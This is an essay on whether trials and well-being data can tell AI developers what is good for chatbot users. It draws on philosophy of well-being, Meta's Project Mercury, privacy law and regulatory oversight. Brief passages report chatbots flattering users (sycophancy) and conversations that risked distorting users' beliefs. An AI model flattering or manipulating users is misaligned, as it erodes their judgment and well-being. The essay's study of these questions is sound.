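Detecting small effects requires a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, that is about 6,300 people per group, more than any of these trials had. OpenAI or Anthropic could recruit that many in a day and follow them for a year, so randomised trials are the most plausible way for developers to learn more than anyone else about how their products affect people. So far, universities and a government institute have done most of this research.

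The average effect can also be close to zero when a few people are badly harmed. This would happen if a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and everyone else better off by 0.02 standard deviations. Luettgau and colleagues looked for such hidden harm and found that 6 to 8% of people crossed the threshold for likely depression or anxiety by the follow-up, with no clear difference between conditions. This suggests that one conversation doesn't commonly cause such harm, but it doesn't rule out rare harms from hundreds of conversations.

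OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, so a random sample of 2,028 users would include only about three. Even a large improvement or decline in their well-being over the month would barely change the average. OpenAI has about a million such users, enough for a separate trial.

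## Whether well-being data can show what is worthwhile

Suppose OpenAI gave a companion chatbot to 10,000 people for a year, kept it from another 10,000, and learned exactly how it changed users' moods, life satisfaction and the number of evenings they spent with friends. A perfectionist could accept every figure and still ask whether spending evenings with a chatbot is a worthwhile way to live.

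Perfectionists hold that what makes a life worthwhile doesn't depend on anyone wanting or enjoying it. Steven Wall's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) explains that it doesn't depend on what people would desire under the right conditions either, so finding out what a well-informed user would want doesn't settle what is worthwhile. Perfectionists also hold that some ways of living have no value even for people who fully embrace them.

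Developers mostly record attitudes. Return visits indicate what people want, mood scales measure how they feel, and regret and life satisfaction are their judgments of how things went. If friendship has a worth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to it, a survey of whether users prefer their chatbot or their friends would neither prove nor refute that, even if 90% gave the same answer.

Attitudes might still be evidence of worth. An audience in tears is some evidence that a film is good, even though the film's quality doesn't consist in people enjoying it. But to know how far to trust the audience, a critic needs some films whose quality she has judged in another way, just as Hausman needs platitudes to tell when people choose well. A developer with a billion ratings but no such judgments couldn't tell how often people like what is worthwhile.

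Developers could also count how often users see their friends, but a count of dinners doesn't include what the dinners are worth.

### Judgments built into the measurements

Researchers who count less time with other people as a bad result have already assumed that human company is good. Their trials rarely record time spent gardening or praying, though some people would value either more than an evening in the pub.

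Standard scales involve similar choices. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend two for judging chatbots' long-term effects. One is the PERMA Profiler, which measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Someone with few ties and no ambitions will tend to score low on relationships and accomplishment, however content he is. The other, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, lets people apply their own standards, which also favours some theories of well-being over others. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, describes a view on which well-being is a person's overall judgment of their life, and argues that this view is a kind of desire theory. A hedonist would object that someone can judge his life a success yet feel wretched most days.

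Researchers can report each outcome separately and let readers weigh them, but a developer has to release one version of its chatbot. Suppose a redesign raises users' mood by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers their contact with friends by 0.1. If the two count equally, the average change is (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = +0.05. If contact counts three times as much as mood, it is (0.2 − 3 × 0.1)/4 = −0.025, which makes the redesign harmful overall. More data would make the 0.2 and the 0.1 more precise, but wouldn't determine which weights to use.

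### Data as one premise of an argument

A perfectionist developer could reply that it never expected data to do the whole job. It might argue like this:

1. Friendship makes a person's life better, whether or not they want it.
2. This design leads people to lose friendships.
3. The design gives them nothing that makes up for the loss.
4. So the design makes their lives worse.

The argument that a chatbot's design is bad because it leaves people with fewer friends combines a judgment that friendship is good with a claim about cause and effect. Data can support the causal claim, and sometimes that is enough. The epidemiologists who showed that smoking causes lung cancer didn't have to prove that lung cancer is bad. Many people who defend companion chatbots and many who fear them agree that friends are good for us but disagree about whether the chatbots leave people with fewer friends. A developer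 that ran large trials could know more about that than anyone else.

Evidence on whether AI use leads people to lose friendships is limited so far. People who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person slightly more, but three weeks with a flattering chatbot didn't reduce the time its users spent with others. Time is also a crude measure of friendship. A man who stops drinking with three colleagues he never liked has less company but may not have lost a friend. To measure the loss of friendship, a researcher first needs some idea of what makes friendship valuable.

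Wall describes two kinds of perfectionist answer to why friendship is good. Some perfectionists tie goods to the development of human nature, so friendship might be good because it exercises our capacities for reason and sympathy. They must then say which capacities are central to human nature and why developing them benefits us, and Wall reports doubts about whether any account can do this and still give plausible results. Others list the goods and must explain why friendship is on the list and, say, stamp collecting isn't. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends objective lists against the charge that nobody has a principled way to decide what belongs on them. Anthropic's appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom is a third answer, probably the one most people would give, and none of the three depends on anything that only a developer knows.

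Researchers can test part of the answer from human nature. If friendship is good because it develops sympathy, psychologists can find out whether it does, and whether talking to a chatbot does too. If people who rehearsed difficult conversations with Claude became kinder and more patient in real ones, a perfectionist of this sort would have to think better of Claude, without changing her view of sympathy.

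The claim that nothing makes up for the loss is often left unstated, and it may be the hardest to defend. Wall points out that a perfectionist can believe in many goods and think that some, such as friendship and understanding, can't be ranked against each other. If a woman gives up a weekly dinner to work through Spinoza's *Ethics* with a chatbot, a developer could measure both the dinners she missed and the philosophy she learned and still have no grounds for calling her worse off. Wall has proposed that a state should be neutral between two ideals of life when reason cannot rank them. A perfectionist developer that accepted this would leave her alone and nudge users only when the replacement is clearly worth less than what they gave up.

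### When every theory gives the same answer

A developer might avoid choosing a theory of well-being. If people who use a new design feel better, get more of what they want and have more friends, hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all agree that those people have gained.

This works for some products. People who used the therapy chatbot Therabot suffered less, they had presumably signed up because they wanted to get better, and nearly everyone counts health as a good. Hersch argues in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that people should find it easier to agree about well-being when making policy than when doing philosophy, and treating depression is a good example.

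Agreement among scores can mislead if the scores share a source of error. If a man answers questions about his mood, his life and his friendships just after hearing good news, the news may raise all three scores.

With companion chatbots, the measures may diverge anyway, as they did when flattery improved people's mood but lowered their opinion of their real conversations. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) are in places more hopeful that the measures will agree. The group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants developers to aim at human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They don't choose among theories of well-being, and suggest that its elements support each other, because virtues help people reach meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. But they also say that the dimensions of flourishing "do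 not reliably align with one another" and trade off differently across cultures and stages of life. This second view seems closer to the truth, and when the dimensions conflict, somebody has to decide which matters more.

Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, proposes a compromise that takes one requirement from each family of theories. Under it, well-being consists of "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences that the person endorses and that are of things really happening. He compares this to three people who settle on watching volleyball because one loves ball games, one wants no physical contact and one prefers teams. Hersch offers the compromise as a guide for policy and doesn't claim that it is the truth about well-being.

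Objective list theorists who accept the endorsement requirement must give up their most distinctive claim, that friendship benefits even someone who doesn't care for it. Simple agreement among the theories is similarly limited, because it can give a developer a well-supported judgment of the good only when people already want and enjoy the thing in question. Perfectionists and their critics disagree about the other cases.

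### Helping people with their own aims

A developer may not want to be a perfectionist. If users tell it what they are trying to do, it can use data to find out which designs help them. This is means paternalism, and Anderson and colleagues have worked out a version of it in some detail.

They argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the model pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

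Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and may be true. After weeks of such replies, the person may still not have faced the obvious, yet no single reply looks bad enough to get a low rating. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train against this, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to see the other person's side. The second trains another model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole series of conversations and favours those that end in less regret or greater clarity.

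Data gathered this way could make a chatbot much more useful to people who want to change. But the data wouldn't support perfectionism, because the user supplies the aim. If a survey found that 80% of companion chatbot users want to see their friends more, the developer would have good reason to offer those users reminders. But a perfectionist thinks friendship is good for the other 20% as well, and the survey isn't evidence for that.

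Anderson and colleagues say they don't depend on any single doctrine of well-being, but some of their targets go beyond users' stated aims. They want models to improve people's relationships and the accuracy of their beliefs, and to flag growing dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. A coach trained on these targets might push a user toward them whatever his own goals were, and could usually cite one of those goals as the reason. They also compare a good adviser to a parent who won't give a child candy on demand. The child wants candy, so the parent is acting on a judgment about what is good for the child.

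They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, can see what it is for and can leave it, though they accept that defaults and labels can still steer people and say that someone should audit both. Consent matters here. On one version of neutrality that Wall describes, a state may promote a view of the good if the people subject to it agree. Similarly, a user who knowingly picks a coach that favours friendship has given it permission to act on that view, though this permission doesn't show that the view is right.

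### Following people's own values

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a related position for governments, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They think a policy meant to improve people's well-being should promote what those people see as good for them, which might be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. The policy should follow people's "personal welfare values", the values they hold about how their own lives go, which are steadier than preferences. For example, a man may prefer to stay in tonight and still think that a life without friends would be bad for him.

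Haybron and Tiberius's position is subjectivist only in practice. As Hersch explains, they accept that people can be wrong about their own good. But they think nobody else has better access to it, and that officials should be able to justify a policy from the point of view of the people it is meant to help. Anthropic's plan to ask people whether Claude is making their lives better "in the ways they want" fits this approach well.

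Hersch has two objections. First, people's views about their own good are hard to separate from their other values. A woman who spends every weekend caring for her father may see this as part of a good life for her, or as a sacrifice she owes him. Second, Haybron and Tiberius say people's values are mostly right and sometimes wrong, but they need some standard to know that. On matters like health and freedom from pain, all the main theories of well-being agree with what most people value, so a policy-maker could use any of them. Where the theories disagree, pragmatic subjectivists can't tell which values are mistaken without relying on one of them.

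The second objection seems right as a point about knowledge. Haybron and Tiberius could still say that a company should go by a user's values because it is his life. Data about his values would then show the company how to treat him with respect, but not what is good for him.

Martha Nussbaum believes that people's ideals are so much a part of their search for meaning that a state that disparages those ideals treats the people who hold them as lesser citizens. Replying to her in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, Wall (2014) denies that respect requires this much deference. He argues that people can revise their views when they meet better arguments, so a government that supports a sound ideal and openly gives valid reasons for it treats its citizens as people who can think. He adds that an adequate account of respect must give some weight to how well people have reasoned.

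Wall's argument suggests that if a developer thinks the companion user should see more of his friends, its chatbot could say so, give a reason and listen to his answer. The developer should not make the chatbot duller after ten o'clock without telling him. Wall answers the charge of disrespect, but he assumes for the sake of argument that the ideal is sound. A developer would still have to show that its ideal is the right one.

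Opponents of perfectionism also argue that pushing people toward good things is self-defeating. Will Kymlicka holds that an activity improves someone's life only if that person endorses its value. Wall replies that this is plausible for religious worship but doesn't apply to everything. Thomas Hurka replies that Kymlicka's claim counts against forcing people into good activities much more than against closing off worthless ones, since people can still choose among the good ones that remain. A developer that wanted to limit companion personas could use Hurka's reply only if the conversations were worthless, and a widower who gets through the night by talking to a persona would deny that they are.

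If Kymlicka is even partly right, perfectionists need attitude data too. Suppose a chatbot persuaded thousands of users to have dinner with friends every week, and a year later most of them said the dinners felt like a chore. A perfectionist who accepted the endorsement requirement would have to conclude that the dinners had done those users little good. Users' approval wouldn't prove that the dinners were worthwhile, but a lack of approval would be strong evidence that they weren't.

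### Who decides what flourishing is

Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities would decide what an AI system should help them become. Someone who wanted a system that only follows instructions could have one. The researchers distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help him live up to his own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals.

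Some of Laukkonen and colleagues' proposals would take effect before any user had chosen anything. They want developers to include more cooperative conversation and more examples of human flourishing in the text that models learn from, because much of a model's later behaviour forms at that stage. Developers would have to decide what flourishing looks like before they could pick the examples. Laukkonen and colleagues hope to limit the reliance on developers' judgment by drawing on many cultures and letting communities adapt the result.

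Another proposal is to measure people's growth in autonomy, skill and resilience, and to count help as successful when users finish a task and become better able to do it alone. A man who wants his tax return done without ever having to understand it would score badly on that measure, even though the preference is his own.

Sharma and colleagues go further in leaving values to the user. They oppose training AI systems to embody values fixed in advance as good, because they think each person has to discover their own. A model that substitutes its judgment for the user's may disempower him, even when the aim is good. On their account, losing a skill is not in itself a harm, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. By the same reasoning, a decline in the companion user's small talk matters only if he needs that skill to understand the world or live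 by his values.

Sharma and colleagues treat regret as useful evidence because people have to discover their values, and so can be wrong about them. But a man can discover that he cares about solitude without learning whether solitude is worth caring about.

Sharma and colleagues are not neutral about everything, since they treat a life led by one's own values as better than a life led by someone else's. Mill's defence of individuality, which Wall counts as a form of perfectionism, rests on much the same idea. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that perfectionists who include autonomy among the goods have reason to favour liberty. A woman who thinks a good life means following her grandparents' customs might not rank autonomy so high. Anthropic can count how often people say "it wasn't me" about a message Claude wrote, but it would need an argument like Mill's to conclude that speaking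 in one's own voice is part of a good life for everyone.

### The companion user after a year

Suppose the companion user has talked to his chatbot every evening for a year. He rates it highly and doesn't regret using it. His WHO-5 score is 60 out of 100, the same as when he started. He now sees friends twice a month, down from six times.

| View | What it supports so far | What could change the verdict |
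|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No clear gain or loss | How he would have felt without the chatbot |
| Desire satisfaction | He is doing well, since he has what he wants | Whether he still wants it once he sees how far his friendships have lapsed |
| Objective list | He has probably lost some of an important good | Whether the friendships have weakened, and what he has gained |
| Perfectionist theory of well-being | Uncertain | Whether he can still comfort a friend or make up after a quarrel |
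| Hersch's compromise | The evenings count in his favour if he sees them for what they are | Whether he believes that the chatbot misses him |
| Pragmatic subjectivism | It depends on his values | Whether he thinks friends are part of a good life for him |
| Sharma and colleagues' account | No sign of disempowerment | Whether the chatbot convinced him that his friends don't care about him |

For a hedonist, the unchanged score does not prove that the chatbot had no effect. If the scores of similar people without one fell from 60 to 52 over the year, perhaps because their friends were moving away, the chatbot left him about 8 points better off. If their scores rose to 66, it left him about 6 points worse off. A randomised trial could show which is true for people like him, but not for him individually.

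The developer could learn a lot by telling him, with his permission, that he sees his friends a third as often as he did, and asking whether he wants that. If he is dismayed, a desire theorist would rate his year lower, and a means paternalist would have a goal to help him reach. If he doesn't mind, neither has much reason to interfere. The question isn't perfectly neutral, because the developer chose to tell him about his friends rather than his sleep or reading.

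An objective list theorist would want to know about the friendships themselves. Two long dinners a month with people who would drive him to hospital may be worth more than six rounds of drinks. His friends might also miss him, which would count against his evenings in even if he is no worse off himself. A developer would have to ask them to find out.

Suppose the answers show that he would have felt the same without the chatbot. He has seen the figures and is content, he knows what he is talking to, and he is as good company as ever. But two old friendships have ended, and a trial shows that people like him usually keep such friends if they have no chatbot. A hedonist sees no harm to him, and a desire theorist sees a small benefit. A pragmatic subjectivist would leave him alone. An objective list theorist may still think he is worse off, and another year of surveys won't change her mind,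 because she accepts all the facts and disagrees only about what the friendships were worth. She could give him a reason, such as that a friend, unlike a chatbot, can need him, and he can judge that reason as well as anyone at OpenAI.

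## Commercial interest, private data and the right to act on them

OpenAI's staff may be no better than ChatGPT's users at judging the worth of friendship, but they could still be best placed to learn how ChatGPT affects friendships. Whether they learn this depends on what data they can see and whether their employer wants to know.

### What developers see and what they miss

Developers have records of all their users' conversations, and they can change the product for a random half of them without asking for volunteers. This power to experiment is probably more useful than the records. For example, OpenAI could make ChatGPT a little less warm for half of its heaviest users, which would let it study devoted users who would never volunteer to give up AI. But it would be experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it.

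Outsiders can get some of this by other means. Several hundred of Zhao and colleagues' participants shared their ChatGPT records. Kirk and colleagues could adjust a chatbot's warmth themselves because Meta had released the underlying model.

Outside researchers usually know more than developers about what happens to users away from the chatbot. British researchers have followed people born in one week of 1970 into their fifties, while ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022. In Denmark, researchers can link official records of income, marriage and prescriptions for almost the whole population. University researchers can also contact people who have deleted a companion app, whereas the company that made it largely loses track of them once they leave. These former users probably include many of the people the app suited least.

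### Privacy and deletion

Privacy rules limit the developer further. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets companies collect personal data only for stated purposes and keep them no longer than those purposes require. It gives extra protection to information about health and sex lives, which companion conversations often contain. OpenAI and Anthropic had models sort conversations, which protects users but makes a puzzling case hard to investigate.

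Developers also delete chats. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, and for up to 30 days if they don't. Suppose 1,000 people take career advice from Claude in January, and Anthropic wants to know in September how it turned out. If half of them allowed long retention and a fifth of those answer a survey, Anthropic can match 100 conversations to results. Those 100 people will have trusted the company with both their chats and their survey answers, so they may not be typical.

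Users still have good reason to want their data deleted. Character.AI, the companion chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chats up for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports an opening bid of $10 million and objections from 42 state attorneys general, who count more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The bid comes to less than 50 cents an account. The attorneys general say the company had promised never to sell the data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data. The sale was still pending on 2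 December.

A researcher could learn a lot from those chats about whether companions are good for their users, but someone who bought the chats could use them to exploit those users.

### Project Mercury

A company that earns money from use also decides which effects of use to study, which results to publish and which to act on. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms alleged a serious example of this in a November 2025 filing, described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025). In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work, did not publish the result, and decided internally that negative media coverage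 of the company had tainted it. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. According to Legal Reader, he also said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and that it ended because they couldn't. Outsiders could not check either version against Meta's internal documents, which were not public when the filing appeared.

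Expectation effects are a problem because there is no placebo for a break from Facebook. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better during a break for that reason alone. The same objection applies to the published deactivation studies, though, and their results point in the same direction as Mercury's.

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments in which users spent five extra weeks away from Facebook or Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) puts the emotional gain at 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Telling people to cut down may do less. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 people in which daily limits of 30 or 60 minutes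 brought no improvement, although most of those asked to cut back exceeded their limits.

So Mercury's finding was probably true and modest, and Meta deserves some credit for helping to produce public evidence against itself. The worrying part of the allegation is that Meta judged the study's flaws after seeing the result. Every study has flaws, so a company that drops flawed studies only when it dislikes their results can mislead the public without publishing anything false.

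Suppose an app lowers people's mood by 0.05 standard deviations, and its maker runs 20 trials, each comparing two groups of 800 people. Each trial's estimate would have a standard error of 0.05, so by chance about three of the 20 would show no harm or a slight benefit. Those three would average a benefit of about 0.03 standard deviations. If the company published only those three, outsiders would read three properly run trials and conclude that the app improved people's mood. A company could prevent this by announcing each trial before it began and promising to publish the result.

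Commercial interest can also affect how much evidence a company demands before it acts. Fortune (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's testimony about why he lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said that he cared about letting people express themselves, and that the examples he had seen were not clear evidence of harm. A sincere neutralist could give the same reasons. But if the person who demands clear evidence also decides which studies continue, that evidence may never be gathered.

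Chatbot companies have a somewhat different interest. A company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, whereas a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra hour. The company charging a flat fee therefore profits most from subscribers who rarely open the app but never cancel. Both kinds of company still need people to come back.

### Awkward findings that developers published

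AI developers have been fairly open so far. OpenAI took part in the MIT trial and admitted that it had overruled its own testers before releasing the 2025 update that made its model flatter users. Anthropic published figures on Claude's sycophancy and on conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. A company that cared only about its image would have kept most of this private.

A company can also gain from admitting faults, especially if it sells itself as careful. Many of these findings concerned rare cases or models the company was already replacing. The most damaging finding would be that people are better off without the product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a trial comparing use of its chatbot with using none. Meta did begin such a study of Facebook, and university researchers have since done one with ChatGPT users.

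Lawsuits may discourage developers from doing this kind of research. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research, which they got through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. If Meta had never run Project Mercury, its opponents would have had less to quote, so a cautious lawyer at an AI company might advise against similar studies.

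### Attempts at outside checks

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' possible harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC (2025) sent the orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. PPC Land reports that the companies had 45 days to answer. In June 2026, the FTC's chairman told MLex (2026) that the agency's report was still to come.

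The report could show which companies look for harm and how hard they look. But the orders concern bad effects on young people, and a company could answer every question without finding out whether any adult was better off.

Anyone can check how a chatbot behaves by using it. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) describes a test in which researchers found that ChatGPT failed to tell parents promptly about unsafe conversations. Outsiders can also use some of the developers' tools, since OpenAI has published the questions that make up its classifiers and Anthropic has published prompts from its studies. A university can test these on chats donated by volunteers to see whether they pick out the right ones, but it can't check OpenAI's totals without OpenAI's conversations. Joint studies with universities partly solve that problem, for as long as the company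 agrees to participate.

The strongest check so far covers social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that it had harmed children, while denying the allegations. A judge has approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The audit will last five years, and Meta says it will also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation (Bracy, *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*).

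Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't see the figures. The auditor's main task is to check whether Meta makes the changes it promised, and Meta could make all of them without improving teenagers' lives. Arturo Béjar, who used to lead child safety work at Meta, wants someone independent to measure the harm young people actually experience.

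Chatbot makers do not yet face requirements this demanding. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to report from July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services. That count would leave out companion users who have never had a crisis. A law requiring every large developer to run and publish well-being trials would do more, partly because no company could then protect itself by not studying how its product affects users.

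### Knowing what is good and having the right to act on it

Suppose an auditor confirmed that OpenAI's trials were sound, and OpenAI was right about the value of friendship. It would then be in a position that banks are sometimes in. A bank may know from card payments that a customer is losing his wages to a betting company before his wife does, and it may rightly think this is bad for him. Several British banks let customers block their own gambling payments, but few people would want the bank to turn on the block without asking.

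The bank's knowledge removes the objection that those in power don't know what is good for people, but not the objection that they need a justification the person can accept. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that a state may use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, want to live with others on fair terms as free and equal people. They still disagree about what makes a life good, and careful thought won't end the disagreement. A policy that depends on one side's view therefore can't be justified to everyone, even if that view is true.

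Quong also thinks that gentle perfectionist policies, such as subsidies for worthwhile pastimes, are usually paternalistic, because they assume that people would choose less well on their own. A developer that quietly made the companion user's persona colder would treat him as someone who decides badly. A bigger trial would provide better evidence, but it would not make that treatment more respectful.

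Many of the developers' rules would pass Quong's test, because a hermit and a socialite can both object to a chatbot that lies to them or pretends to be hurt when they log off. But OpenAI's rule against weakening a user's desire for human company is harder to justify to the hermit.

Critics of this kind of view reply that reasonable people disagree about justice too, so the test would let a state do very little. Quong answers that reasonable people who argue about justice share a commitment to fairness and can appeal to it, while people who argue about the good life may share no starting point. The second claim seems too pessimistic about illness or unwanted loneliness, which nearly everyone agrees are bad, but about right for whether a contented man needs more friends.

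In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues raise a related complaint about who gets to decide. They count 17 outside commenters whom Anthropic credits on Claude's constitution, all based in the United States or Europe, and could find no human rights expert among them. They quote a reviewer, David Jay, who called the constitution a document about values "but not about governance". Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 users included far more people, but those users had no vote on what Anthropic did with their answers.

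### Users can leave

A developer can reply that Quong is writing about states, which can fine or imprison people who never agreed to their rules. OpenAI can't do that, and its users can cancel. A meditation retreat doesn't wrong its guests by taking away their phones, since they knew about the rule when they booked. Similarly, one company could sell a chatbot that urges people to see their friends, another could sell one that never mentions them, and customers could choose. This might suit people better than having every developer try to be neutral.

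The reply is strong when users know about the rule and have somewhere else to go, but often they don't. Few people read the Model Spec, and users can't object to a nudge they haven't noticed. A handful of companies make the leading models, and OpenAI's root-level rules also bind the businesses that build on its models, so a user who switches to another app might find the same rule there. Users could download an open model and shape its character themselves, but most won't.

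Attachment makes leaving harder still. The people who protested the loss of GPT-4o were free to cancel, but no other company could sell them the model they missed. The right to cancel is little help to someone who regards a persona as his partner and dislikes how it has changed, because cancelling means losing the partner altogether. For the same reason, a company that indulges its most attached users can't treat their staying as consent. The freedom to leave is most useful to casual users, whom a rule about reliance hardly affects. Developers could make leaving easier for attached users by letting them take a persona's memories to a rival, but they would risk losing some of their most loyal customers.
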